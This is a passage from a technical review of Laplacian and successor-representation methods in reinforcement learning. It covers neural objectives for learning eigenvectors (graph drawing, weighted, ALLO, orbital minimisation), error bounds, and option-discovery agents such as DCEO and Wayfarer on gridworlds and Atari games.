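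An experiment in a four-room maze compared the ordinary successor representation (SR) with a hierarchical version. Each agent learned to reach a goal 10 steps from the start and then a different goal 18 steps away, and all agents could use the same eight eigenoptions. Over 20 runs, the ordinary SR changed significantly more between the two goals than the hierarchical one did. Agents that used the hierarchical SR to represent states also adapted to the new goal more efficiently. The walls were the same throughout, so the change in the ordinary SR is direct evidence that an SR learned during a task partly describes the task.

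Yu and Lengyel's description of their map as "policy-agnostic" is too strong, because the options come from the SR of a random walk and a high-level policy still chooses among them. When the agent can practise beforehand, they recommend a version that averages over the optimal policies for a set of practice tasks, so the map also depends on which tasks are chosen. An agent that practised only in one wing of a building would presumably get a map of that wing.

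The clearest pictures in the paper come from non-negative matrix factorisation, which Yu and Lengyel used to split the matrix into non-negative parts. Some of these parts have high values at the bottlenecks, while the eigenvectors of the same matrix spread across the whole maze. So the method may well find doorways, but this doesn't show that eigenvectors do.

### One reference policy for everything

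The last remedy, which Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use, is to compute values under one fixed policy, regardless of how the agent acts. This *reference policy* can be a uniform random walk, a policy from an earlier task, or the agent's exploration averaged over time.

Whether the map shows the environment or the policy depends on how their online agent weights the transitions it observes. If it weights each transition by the number of times it has made it, the resulting graph describes its average behaviour during training, with larger weights along the routes to the goal. If it uses binary weights, which record only whether a transition has ever occurred, then once it has tried every transition the graph is that of a uniform random walk, except around the goal, where episodes end. Binary weights gave better returns in their gridworld over five runs.

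This works well for the avoided door. Replacing the agent's choices with uniform ones changes the entry for state 3 from 0.98 to 0.58, and a single trip through the door adds it to the graph. It works less well for the jammed door, because after one success, binary weights give success and failure equal probability, although the door fails 97% of the time. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues don't face this problem because every action in their gridworld is deterministic. In an uncertain environment, it would be better to count the outcomes of each action separately and then impose the uniform policy.

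The reference policy can also mislead an agent that relies on it. The paper gives the example of a mouse that can reach a piece of cheese only through a narrow corridor with walls of lava. The mouse could walk down the middle, but a random walk would probably end in the lava. The corridor therefore has a negative value under the reference policy, and a mouse that relies on those values never goes in. The lava tiles were removed from the paper's test environment for this reason.

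Still, a fixed reference policy is the most sensible of these remedies for comparing maps. The eigenvectors continue to depend on the policy, but the policy is stated and is the same for every map.

### When the policy is what one wants to see

For some purposes, the map should reflect the policy. Evaluating a particular policy requires a representation suited to that policy's value function, and one based on the uniform random walk may be a poor substitute.

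Giorgi and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. They use a setting where the agent cares about its average reward, and approximate the value function v of a fixed policy with the first k eigenvectors of that policy's symmetrised Laplacian. If v_k is the best such approximation, then

‖v − v_k‖² ≤ ‖r̄‖² / (λ₂ λ_{k+1})

Here r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average, λ₂ and λ_{k+1} are Laplacian eigenvalues, and the norms weight each state by the time the agent spends there. In 15 × 15 gridworlds with 1 to 50 walls, the error rose as more walls lowered λ₂.

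A policy can lower λ₂ even if the walls stay the same. In the six-state maze, λ₂ is 0.146 for the uniform agent and 0.0066 for the agent that avoids the door. With the same rewards and two eigenvectors, the bound on the error is almost five times larger for the second agent. It should be larger, because an agent that almost never changes rooms averages out little of the difference between a good room and a bad one, whether or not the door is open.

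Because the SR depends on the policy, it can also show what an agent does. Someone who knows either the environment or the policy can tell the jammed door from the avoided one. For example, the maze's builder, who knows the door works, can recover P from the SR, see the entry of 0.01, and conclude that the agent uses the door 1% of the time. This works whenever the actions in a state lead to different next states.

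Eigenvectors are often the wrong place to look for the agent's policy. For the agent that walks straight to state 6, the only non-constant eigenvector marks the starting state. But the first row of its SR shows which states the agent passes through, and the entries for the states before the goal get smaller in the order the agent visits them.

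## Learning the eigenvectors with neural networks

Directly computing every eigenvector of a matrix takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, as Shehmar and colleagues point out, so a maze with ten times as many states takes about a thousand times as long. If the agent's position is continuous, nobody can list all the states. The agent also never sees the transition matrix, only the moves it makes.

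*The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) replaced the matrix with a neural network that takes an observation and returns d numbers, one for each eigenvector. The network can give a value for any observation, even one the agent has never had, so each output is an eigenfunction rather than a list with one entry per state.

### From smoothness to a loss

The smooth eigenvectors are the patterns that change least along the agent's transitions, and an agent can measure that change from experience. If fₖ(s) is the network's k-th output in state s, the graph drawing objective is

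G = ½ E[ Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))² ]

Here E is an average over observed moves from s to s′. For a single output with a mean square of 1, G is the score from the earlier section on rooms, so the second eigenvector of the six-state maze gives 0.146. Each training step computes G on a batch of recorded moves and adjusts the network slightly to lower G.

On its own, G is lowest when every output is 0 everywhere. The outputs also have to be orthonormal, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two averages to 0. Wu and her co-authors can't enforce this exactly in a network, so they add a penalty:

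G + b Σⱼₖ (E[fⱼ(s) fₖ(s)] − δⱼₖ)²

Here δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring an average over one batch would add the batch's sampling noise to the loss, so the method estimates the average from two independent samples and multiplies the two estimates.

Wu and colleagues also sample pairs of states separated by a random number of steps instead of a single step, and report better results on control tasks. When P is symmetric, random spacing leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but spreads out the small eigenvalues. If the walk continues with probability 0.9 after each step, Laplacian eigenvalues of 0.0004 and 0.0010 become 0.0040 and 0.0099.

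### Any rotation will do

The graph drawing objective depends only on the space that the outputs span together, so the network can return any rotation of the eigenvectors, even when no two eigenvalues are equal. With two outputs in the six-state maze, the intended answer is the constant pattern and the second eigenvector, but their sum and difference, scaled to the right length, give the same loss of 0.146. The sum is (1.51, 1.51, 1.16, 0.26, −0.10, −0.10), and the difference is its mirror image, up to sign. Each of these vectors happens to mark one room, which makes it easy to interpret, but a mixture of ten eigenvectors is usually much harder to interpret.

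Wu and colleagues' test could not detect this problem. They made the network's outputs orthonormal and measured how far G was above its minimum, so any rotation of the correct eigenvectors scored perfectly. The test used a four-room gridworld with 152 states, a uniform random policy and random starting states. The network's input was the state's number, its coordinates or a 15 × 15 image. The network scored better than two earlier methods by Machado and his co-authors, one of which decomposes a matrix of recorded transitions and the other a matrix of learned SRs.

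A stricter test compares each output with the eigenvector it should match. The usual measure is the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns agree up to sign and scale and 0 if they are orthogonal. Wang and colleagues applied it in two gridworlds and two continuous mazes, where outputs trained with the graph drawing objective scored between 0.22 and 0.31.

Rotating the outputs doesn't change the plain distances between states or the value functions that the outputs can represent. Wu and colleagues used the plain distances to reward agents for approaching a goal, and the agents learned faster in several mazes. But the pictures, the eigenoptions and the rescaled distances require the individual eigenvectors.

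### Unequal weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give each output its own weight in G, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0. If the network rotates two correct outputs i and j into each other by an angle θ, the weighted loss rises by

(cᵢ − cⱼ)(λⱼ − λᵢ) sin²θ

where λᵢ and λⱼ are their Laplacian eigenvalues. With equal weights this is zero, which is the original fault. With decreasing weights it is positive, so the smoothest pattern belongs in the first output, the next smoothest in the second, and so on. Wang and colleagues used the weights d, d − 1, …, 1. This amounts to adding up the graph drawing objective for the first output alone, for the first two together, for the first three, and so on, with the penalty treated the same way.

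They trained networks with ten outputs on data from a uniform random policy with random starts. The average similarity over three runs was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every setting except the continuous maze PointMaze, where it was 0.78. Scores were about as high for image inputs as for coordinates.

The formula also shows that this method is weak when two eigenvalues are close, because the loss then barely rises when the outputs mix. For eigenvalues of 0.0004 and 0.0010 and weights that differ by 1, even exchanging the two outputs completely adds only 0.0006 to the loss, which sampling noise can easily hide.

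The penalty also makes the outputs too small. An output that matches an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ settles at a mean square of 1 − λ/(2b) instead of 1. With b = 2, that is 0.96 for an eigenvalue of 0.146 and 0.75 for an eigenvalue of 1. A larger b reduces the error but makes the network harder to train. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) found that the best b for the weighted objective varied from one environment to another. Earlier work had tuned such settings by checking the similarity to the exact eigenvectors, which is possible only in environments small enough to solve without a network.

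Gomez and his co-authors also argue that a finite penalty explains why the weighted objective can produce rotated eigenvectors. Their proof shows only that the outputs can't all be exactly orthonormal at a resting point of training. This doesn't rule out the true eigenvectors, because slightly shortened versions of them aren't orthonormal either and are a resting point of the weighted objective. The evidence against the weighted objective therefore comes from experiments.

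### The augmented Lagrangian objective

Their replacement, the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), drops the unequal weights. Writing ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f(s)g(s) over states, the objective is

max over β, min over f: G + Σ βⱼₖ (⟨fⱼ, sg(fₖ)⟩ − δⱼₖ) + b Σ (⟨fⱼ, sg(fₖ)⟩ − δⱼₖ)²

Both sums run over pairs with k ≤ j. The operator sg, for *stop-gradient*, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when the program calculates how to adjust the network. If outputs 1 and 2 overlap, the penalty therefore changes only output 2. Output 1 can learn the smoothest pattern, and each later output can learn the smoothest pattern orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This has the same effect as solving for one eigenvector at a time, but the network learns them all together.

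The numbers βⱼₖ are dual variables, which act as adjustable weights on the constraint violations. Training raises β₂₂ while the mean square of output 2 is above 1 and lowers it while the mean square is below 1, so β₂₂ stops changing only when the mean square is exactly 1. At that point, the constraint term has to balance the pull of G towards zero, which requires β₂₂ = −2λ₂. In the six-state maze, β₂₂ would settle at about −0.29, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.146. The objective thus yields the eigenvalues along with the eigenvectors.

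Gomez and colleagues prove that the correctly ordered eigenvectors are the only stable equilibrium, provided that no eigenvalue repeats and b is greater than 2. The eigenvectors in the wrong order are also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. For instance, if output 1 has settled on the third eigenvector, mixing in a little of the second lowers its score, and no constraint prevents the mixing. They tested this by shuffling the outputs every 20,000 training steps in 12 gridworlds, and the network recovered the right order each time.

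### Accuracy where the answer is known

In their main comparison, Gomez and colleagues collected a million transitions in each of 12 gridworlds, using a uniform random policy and uniformly random starting states. The networks learned 11 eigenvectors, including the constant one, from either the agent's coordinates or an image with one pixel per tile. The table gives the average cosine similarity for six of the gridworlds, over 50 to 60 runs.

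| Gridworld | ALLO, coordinates | Unequal weights, coordinates | ALLO, pixels | Unequal weights, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GridMaze-17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GridRoom-4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GridRoom-32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With coordinates, ALLO came very close to the exact eigenvectors in 11 of the 12 gridworlds. The exception, GridRoomSym-4, has several pairs of equal eigenvalues, so there is no unique answer to match. (This may not be the whole explanation, because GridRoom-1 also has such pairs and scored 0.99.)

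With pixels as input, ALLO fully succeeded in only six gridworlds. In some runs, the network's output collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues suspect the cause was the training settings, which they had reused from the experiments with coordinates. They could detect the collapse because they had the exact eigenvectors for comparison. Without that comparison in a large environment, a network could settle on the wrong smooth pattern unnoticed.

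Eigenvectors with a high cosine similarity can also differ visibly. In the six-state maze, the second eigenvectors of the uniform agent and of the agent that almost never uses the door have a cosine similarity of 0.97, although they describe very different behaviour.

The eigenvalues were less accurate than the eigenvectors. In GridRoom-4, the second eigenvalue is 0.049, and ALLO's average estimate was 0.039. In GridRoom-64, the true value is 0.0004, and the estimate was 0.0007. The estimates varied little between runs, so averaging more runs would not remove the error. The error affects rescaled distances, which divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. In GridRoom-64, it would make the most important coordinate about a quarter too short. ALLO's estimates were still better than those from an earlier method based on the weighted objective.

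Gomez and colleagues then removed parts of ALLO in one maze, GridMaze-19. The stop-gradient made a large difference, as did gradually increasing b during training. Removing the dual variables didn't make the eigenvectors less accurate, but without them the method no longer gives eigenvalues. Shehmar and colleagues use both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues in their planner, ALPS. They also found that the starting value of b matters little.

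### An alternative from chemistry

Physicists and chemists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they needed the lowest-energy states of many electrons and wanted to avoid the cost of keeping them orthogonal. Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, adapted their solution to neural networks. For a symmetric matrix A with no negative eigenvalues, and a matrix V whose columns are the candidate eigenvectors, the loss is

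−2 tr(VᵀAV) + tr(VᵀV VᵀAV)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The loss has no constraint and no penalty, yet its minimum is an orthonormal set that spans the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With one column, V = cw, where w is an eigenvector of length 1 and eigenvalue μ, the loss is μ(1 − c²)² − μ. If μ is positive, this is lowest when c is 1 or −1, so the length comes out right without any tuning.

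If μ is negative, the loss falls without limit as c grows. P can have negative eigenvalues, such as −0.52 in the six-state maze. Ryu and his co-authors therefore add the identity matrix to P, which raises every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. They show that a shift like this is equivalent to adding the usual orthonormality penalty, except that the strength of the penalty no longer affects the minimum.

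The basic loss still allows rotations. The researchers remove them either with stop-gradients, much as in ALLO, or by summing the losses for the first output, the first two, the first three and so on, as Wang and colleagues' weights do. Their proof again requires distinct eigenvalues.

They tested both versions on the same suite of gridworlds, with a million transitions from a uniform random policy and coordinates as input. Both did about as well as ALLO, without a barrier coefficient or growth rate to tune, though the comparison used only four runs of their method and ten of ALLO. The hard cases were GridMaze-26, GridMaze-32, GridRoom-32 and GridRoom-64, whose eigenvalues are very close together. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a low similarity there needn't mean that learning failed, since a mixture of two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues is almost as smooth as either one. That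 is fair for many uses, but someone interpreting pictures of the individual eigenvectors would still have the wrong pictures. Gomez and colleagues reported average similarities above 0.99 for ALLO in all four mazes, so the individual eigenvectors can be learned there.

### When the policy changes during training

All of these accuracy tests used data from one fixed policy. An agent learning a task changes its policy, which changes the eigenvectors it is trying to estimate. In 2025, Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi proposed a simplified objective for learning the representation online, according to Giorgi and colleagues' survey of related work.

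Suppose the agent in the six-state maze starts with the uniform policy and later almost stops using the door. If the network trains on equal amounts of data from both periods, the entry for state 3 in the second eigenvector is 0.73. The correct values are 0.56 for the first policy and 0.98 for the second. The value 0.73 would be correct for an agent that chose between the two policies at random, with equal probability, at every step. Discarding old data avoids this mixture, but the network keeps its old outputs until further training corrects them.

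How far the eigenvectors move depends on both the size of the policy change and the gaps between eigenvalues. The six-state maze has a wide gap between its second and third eigenvalues, so even such a large change in the use of the door leaves a similarity of 0.97. In an open square room, the left–right and top–bottom patterns have the same eigenvalue. A slight preference for horizontal moves puts the top–bottom pattern second, while a vertical preference puts it third. If an agent drifted between these preferences, its second and third eigenvectors would keep swapping even though its behaviour hardly changed.

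### From errors in eigenvectors to errors in values

Giorgi and colleagues work out how much an imperfect set of eigenvectors can distort a value function. The setting is the average-reward one from the previous section, with v as the value function of a fixed policy. If v̂ₖ is the best approximation of v from k learned eigenvectors, then

‖v − v̂ₖ‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖ √(1/(λ₂λₖ₊₁)) + ‖v‖ √(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ))

The first term is the earlier bound for exact eigenvectors, and covers the error from keeping only k of them. The proof first shows that the total change in v along transitions is at most ‖r̄‖²/λ₂, where r̄ is the reward minus its average. The part of v outside the first k eigenvectors contributes at least λₖ₊₁ to that total for each unit of its squared length, so it can't be large.

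The second term is new and covers errors in learning. ε is the amount by which the network's G exceeds the lowest possible value. The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one left out. If the gap is small, the network can replace a pattern it should keep with one it should leave out while barely increasing G. The factor ‖v‖ converts the resulting error into units of value. The bound assumes that the outputs are exactly orthonormal and that the agent finds the best weights for combining them, so real errors can be larger.

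The table shows this applied to the six-state maze with a reward of 1 in state 6 and k = 2. The last row uses the other agent's eigenvectors, which are outdated.

| | Uniform agent | Agent that avoids the door |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ | 0.146 | 0.0066 |
| Size of the value function, ‖v‖ | 1.34 | 25.5 |
| Bound on the error with exact eigenvectors | 0.97 | 4.59 |
| Actual error with exact eigenvectors | 0.32 | 0.33 |
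| Actual error with the other agent's eigenvectors | 0.46 | 5.66 |

The bound from the previous section is much larger for the second agent, but the actual error with exact eigenvectors hardly changes. When P is symmetric, as it is here, that error is at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which doesn't involve λ₂. A single strong bottleneck is therefore not a problem in itself, since one eigenvector can represent most of the difference in value between the two rooms, but that eigenvector has to be accurate. Using the outdated eigenvector, which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the correct one, raises the second agent's error from 0.33 to 5.66.

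More bottlenecks cause a different problem. If the environment has more weakly connected regions than the agent has eigenvectors, λₖ₊₁ is also small, and even exact eigenvectors can miss large differences in value. Each eigenvector of such a maze can show a clear contrast between regions, but representing the maze's values can still require many eigenvectors.

The rising errors in Giorgi and colleagues' 15 × 15 gridworlds are consistent with this. The researchers used 20 eigenvectors, either exact or learned with the graph drawing objective, and over five seeds the error increased with both as they added walls. The error with exact eigenvectors fell as they used more of them. But the experiment doesn't isolate λ₂, because adding walls tends to lower the other eigenvalues too, including λ₂₁. The researchers also report absolute errors, which can rise just because the values become larger.

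The second term of the bound also suggests how many eigenvectors to keep. In GridRoom-64, the fifth and sixth eigenvalues are 0.0020 and 0.0021, and the seventh is 0.0035. To keep the learning term below a tenth of ‖v‖, an agent with five eigenvectors needs ε to be below about 0.0000005. With six eigenvectors, ε can be about 14 times larger, because the agent now keeps both of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. The network may still mix those two with each other, which would distort plots of them but not affect the value estimates.

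## Reading learned eigenvectors in Atari games

The accuracy tests in the last section used mazes small enough that their eigenvectors could be computed exactly. Atari 2600 games have far too many states for that, so we have no exact eigenvectors to compare with the network's.

Researchers have instead watched where agents go when they follow an eigenfunction, coloured the screen with its values, worked out which pixels affect it, and counted the points agents score. An inaccurate eigenfunction can do well on any of these tests, so the details of each one matter.

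### Counting features instead of states

In *Eigenoption Discovery*, Machado and colleagues tried to learn the SR from pixels. The SR counts visits to states, which is impossible when nobody can list the states, so they counted features. Their network compresses each screen s into a list of numbers φ(s). Another part of the network then estimates the successor features, the expected discounted sum of those numbers over the future:

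ψ(s) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

If every state had its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, ψ(s) would be the row of the SR for s.

Training on this prediction alone fails, because a network whose features are always 0 predicts them perfectly. The network therefore also has to predict the next screen from the current features and the agent's action, and only this second task trains the features. The researchers hoped this task would favour the parts of the screen the agent controls.

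They recorded 500,000 samples of uniformly random play in each of Bank Heist, Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. After training, they let the agent play at random for another 50,000 steps, stacked the successor features as the rows of a matrix, and took what they call its right eigenvectors (presumably right singular vectors, since the matrix isn't square). Each vector e gives every feature a weight, and the eigenpurpose rewards increases in the weighted sum e · φ(s). This procedure would recover the eigenvectors of the SR if there were one feature per state, P were symmetric and every state were visited equally often. That isn't guaranteed with learned features, because the result also depends on which features the network learns.

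The options were approximate too. For each eigenpurpose, the researchers used the game's emulator to try every action one step ahead and took the one with the highest immediate reward, rather than learning a policy. They then plotted where the player's character spent its time.

In three of the four games, some options took the character to a corner or another relevant place and kept it there. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and opens doors in a network of rooms, these places included some that other researchers had considered good subgoals. No option reached the key, which Machado and colleagues attributed to the method's one-step lookahead. The method was ineffective in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and they gave the same explanation.

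This is weak evidence that the eigenvectors were maps. An agent that looks one step ahead stops at any local peak, so a bumpy function with no large-scale structure could also hold it in one place. The plots also show only a selection of options. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, point out that someone had to inspect dozens of eigenfunctions to find the interesting ones. With that many, a few options might well end somewhere interesting by chance.

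### Deep covering eigenoptions

Klissarov and Machado trained a network on the graph drawing objective with unequal weights, without using the SR. Their algorithm, deep covering eigenoptions (DCEO), runs the option discovery cycle continuously while the agent plays. It learns the eigenfunctions from recorded moves, learns an option for each eigenfunction, and learns the values of primitive actions from the task's reward.

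The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. When it explores, it either takes a random action or follows a randomly chosen option, which stops with probability 1/10 at each step. The eigenfunctions start out random, so the options are initially trained on arbitrary rewards and improve as the representation does.

DCEO was the only one of four algorithms to earn reward consistently in two first-person 3D mazes. In Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 2,500 points over five runs within a few million steps. A well-known alternative, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching screens that a network predicts badly. In an earlier run of 2 billion steps, random network distillation passed 2,500 points after about 200 million steps. Klissarov and Machado didn't have the resources to run DCEO for that long.

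The pictures in the paper come from random walks, not from the agents that earned these scores. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers coloured each position that Panama Joe occupied in the first room by the eigenfunction's value there. The first two eigenfunctions pointed to places on the way to the key, so there was no need to search through dozens of them. For a 3D version of the four-room maze, the researchers placed the agent at different positions, always facing the same way, and plotted the values on a view from above. Following the first eigenfunction takes the agent from room to room.

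Klissarov and Machado also plotted an agent's eigenfunctions as it learned in a nine-room gridworld. At first the plots looked random. As the agent covered more of the maze, the eigenfunctions began to vary in different directions across the part it had seen. Once the agent had found the goal, they reflected its policy as well as the layout. They argue that tracking the policy addresses the criticism that Laplacian options depend on the policy. That may be true for control, but the policy's influence makes the plots harder to read as maps of the maze.

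### What a plot of positions leaves out

A picture that gives each position one colour ignores everything else about the state. Suppose a corridor has five cells and a key at its right end. The agent can pick the key up there and put it back. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether it has the key, so the ten states form a chain, from the left end to the key and back to the left end with the key in hand. This is the ten-state corridor again, folded in half:

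| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvector without the key | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Second eigenvector with the key | −1 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plot that averaged over both cases would be blank, although the eigenvector is exact and has a simple shape.

Klissarov and Machado found the same kind of structure in a small game where the agent must fetch a key from another room and return to a locked door. They avoided the problem by drawing separate pictures of positions before and after the agent gets the key. Following the first eigenfunction took the agent to the key and then back the other way. They suggest that picking up a key is like passing through a bottleneck, since it leads from one large set of observations to another. This bottleneck exists in the graph of states but doesn't correspond to a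 location on the floor plan.

A network computes its output from what the agent observes, so it assigns the same value to two states that look identical, even if they are far apart. This can easily happen in a first-person maze where every room has the same walls.

### Lamps, cars and timers

Many things in a video game also change regardless of what the agent does. Researchers call this variation exogenous, and variation that depends on the agent's actions endogenous. Exogenous variation is a problem because the Laplacian ranks patterns by how slowly they change, whatever the cause.

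Suppose a lamp in the six-state maze switches on or off with probability 0.01 at each step, regardless of what the agent does. A state now includes both the agent's position and the lamp's setting. Because these change independently, multiplying an eigenvector over positions by an eigenvector over lamp settings gives an eigenvector of the whole system, and their eigenvalues for P multiply too. The pattern that is +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off has an eigenvalue of 0.98 for P, so its Laplacian eigenvalue is 0.02. The pattern that separates the rooms still has a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.146, so the second eigenvector now shows whether the lamp is on instead of which room the agent is in.

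With three such lamps, the first seven non-constant eigenvectors would describe the lamps and their combinations. The eigenvector that separates the rooms would come ninth, counting the constant one, so an agent that learned only the first six could not use them to locate the door.

Similarly, the positions of a car that takes n steps to cross the screen and reappear at the other side form a one-way ring of n states. Once we symmetrise the ring, its smoothest non-constant patterns have a Laplacian eigenvalue of 1 − cos(2π/n), which is about 0.002 for n = 100. Slower cars have a larger n, so their patterns have smaller eigenvalues and come earlier in the order.

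These eigenvectors are valid, because the lamp and the cars are part of the environment and change slowly. But with an eigenoption based on the lamp, the agent earns the same expected reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

### Wayfarer

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) designed an agent called Wayfarer, partly to deal with this problem. Its three neural networks learn at the same time from a shared replay buffer, which stores up to a million of the agent's moves.

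The representation network learns six eigenfunctions with ALLO. Its encoder, which turns a screen into features, is also trained on an inverse-dynamics task. In this task, the network uses the features of two screens a few steps apart to predict the first action the agent took between them. In Freeway, the change in the player's vertical position helps with this prediction, but the positions of the cars usually don't. The task therefore favors features that represent the player over features that represent the cars.

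The skill network learns ten options, the usual pair for each of the five non-constant eigenfunctions. The reward is the change in the eigenfunction over three steps.

The main network chooses among the ten options and the console's 18 primitive actions, and learns their values from the game's score. An option stops with probability 0.2 at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. The main network has its own encoder, so the agent can still take the cars into account when it decides whether to cross.

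The inverse-dynamics task doesn't force the encoder to discard exogenous variation. The Laplacian objective trains the same encoder, and encoding the position of a slow car is an easy way to lower that objective. The task may also separate exogenous variation from what the agent controls less well as the agent improves. An agent that has learned to wait for a gap in the traffic chooses its actions according to the cars, so the cars help to predict those actions. Two consecutive screens often show which action the agent took, even ignoring the cars, but two screens several steps apart may not.

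ALLO's accuracy in gridworlds doesn't automatically carry over either. Those tests used a fixed random policy, whereas Wayfarer's policy changes throughout training. The proof by Gomez and colleagues also requires a penalty strength b above 2, but Wayfarer keeps b at 0.5 so that unfamiliar screens don't destabilise training. Its eigenfunctions may still be accurate, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

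### Scores

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games that earlier researchers had selected because they are hard to explore or have long delays between actions and rewards. They used the same settings for every game, with five runs of 200 million frames each. They compared Wayfarer with Rainbow and IQN, two standard agents whose components it reuses, and with DreamerV3, which learns a model of each game and trains on experience simulated by that model. The table gives the average score over the last tenth of training.

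| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | 0 | −3 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
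| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |

Wayfarer scores highest of the four agents in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where Rainbow and IQN mostly score close to zero. It does badly in Beam Rider, and in Skiing it does worse than random play, which scores −17,098.

Wayfarer has the highest median score across the ten games, but DreamerV3 has the highest mean. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, the medians are 0.69 for Wayfarer, 0.40 for DreamerV3, 0.23 for IQN and 0.13 for Rainbow. The means are much closer together, at 0.54 for Wayfarer, 0.58 for DreamerV3, 0.49 for IQN and 0.48 for Rainbow.

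The agents also played under different conditions. The Rainbow and IQN results come from a public collection in which the agents had fewer irrelevant actions to choose from, received a signal when they lost a life, and played without "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action. Lintunen and Machado note that these conditions may favour the older agents. DreamerV3 gathers experience from several copies of the game at once, while Wayfarer plays only one.

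The researchers then tested Wayfarer with parts removed, using three runs of 100 million frames per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean was 1.21 times as high. Removing the inverse-dynamics task also lowered overall scores. A version that used options only for exploration, as DCEO does, was competitive in the games hardest to explore but did worse overall.

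That version also explored differently from the full agent, taking random actions on a fixed schedule instead of adding noise to its value estimates. Another version that explored on the same schedule but still learned option values did only slightly better, so most of the gap may come from the exploration method rather than the option values. The slight gain is still interesting because Kotamreddy and Machado had struggled to get any from option values with neural networks.

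These experiments suggest that the options help, but they don't show that the eigenfunctions are accurate, because no version replaced them with other functions. An agent rewarded for changing five arbitrary smooth functions of the screen might also explore better than one with no options.

Two maze results also give reason to doubt that good scores need accurate eigenvectors. In the maze of rooms that Machado and colleagues studied, options helped even before the SR used to derive them covered every room properly. Klissarov and Machado closed most of the hallways in their nine-room maze halfway through training, and DCEO still adapted faster than the alternatives. They attribute this partly to options learned in the old layout that remained useful.

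### Following one eigenfunction

The behaviour of a single option is better evidence about an eigenfunction than the score, because the option's only reward comes from that eigenfunction. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches a town for evidence. Lintunen and Machado ran an option for the smoothest non-constant eigenfunction with its stopping rule turned off. After 6% of training, it brought the detective to a gun, an important item that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with primitive actions.

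An option rewarded only for changing the eigenfunction in one direction is unlikely to make such a journey unless the eigenfunction keeps changing that way along much of the route. This suggests that the network had learned structure on the scale of the town, not just of one screen. However, this is only one route in one game, and the researchers call their examples anecdotal.

Purposeful movement can also come from the option's policy alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers took two options from a point when the agent had seen only the first room, and started them in other rooms. The options still used ladders and ropes and avoided the skulls, which kill the player's character on contact. The skill network generalised impressively, but the eigenfunctions had never been trained on those rooms. An agent can therefore cross a room sensibly even if its eigenfunctions contain no useful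 map of it.

### How to compute an attribution map

To see what the eigenfunctions respond to, Lintunen and Machado drew attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that matter to a network's output. They used a method that Jacob Hilton described in 2024, in a note called *A basis-invariant version of attribution*. For an eigenfunction u, it works as follows:

1. Take a set of screens from the replay buffer and write each one as a list x with one number per pixel.
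2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of these lists. It records how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together.
3. For each screen, compute the gradient ∇u, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Average the products ∇u ∇uᵀ over all the screens to get a second matrix, Γ.
4. Choose a small number k, and look for the k patterns of pixels that preserve as much as possible of the variation that affects u. Formally, find a projection Q of rank at most k that minimises tr((I − Q) Σ (I − Q)ᵀ Γ).
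5. Arrange each pattern in the shape of the screen and draw it.

The projection Q keeps k patterns and discards the rest of the variation. The quantity in step 4 estimates how much discarding it would change the output. If Γ is the identity matrix, every pixel matters equally and the method reduces to principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the screens.

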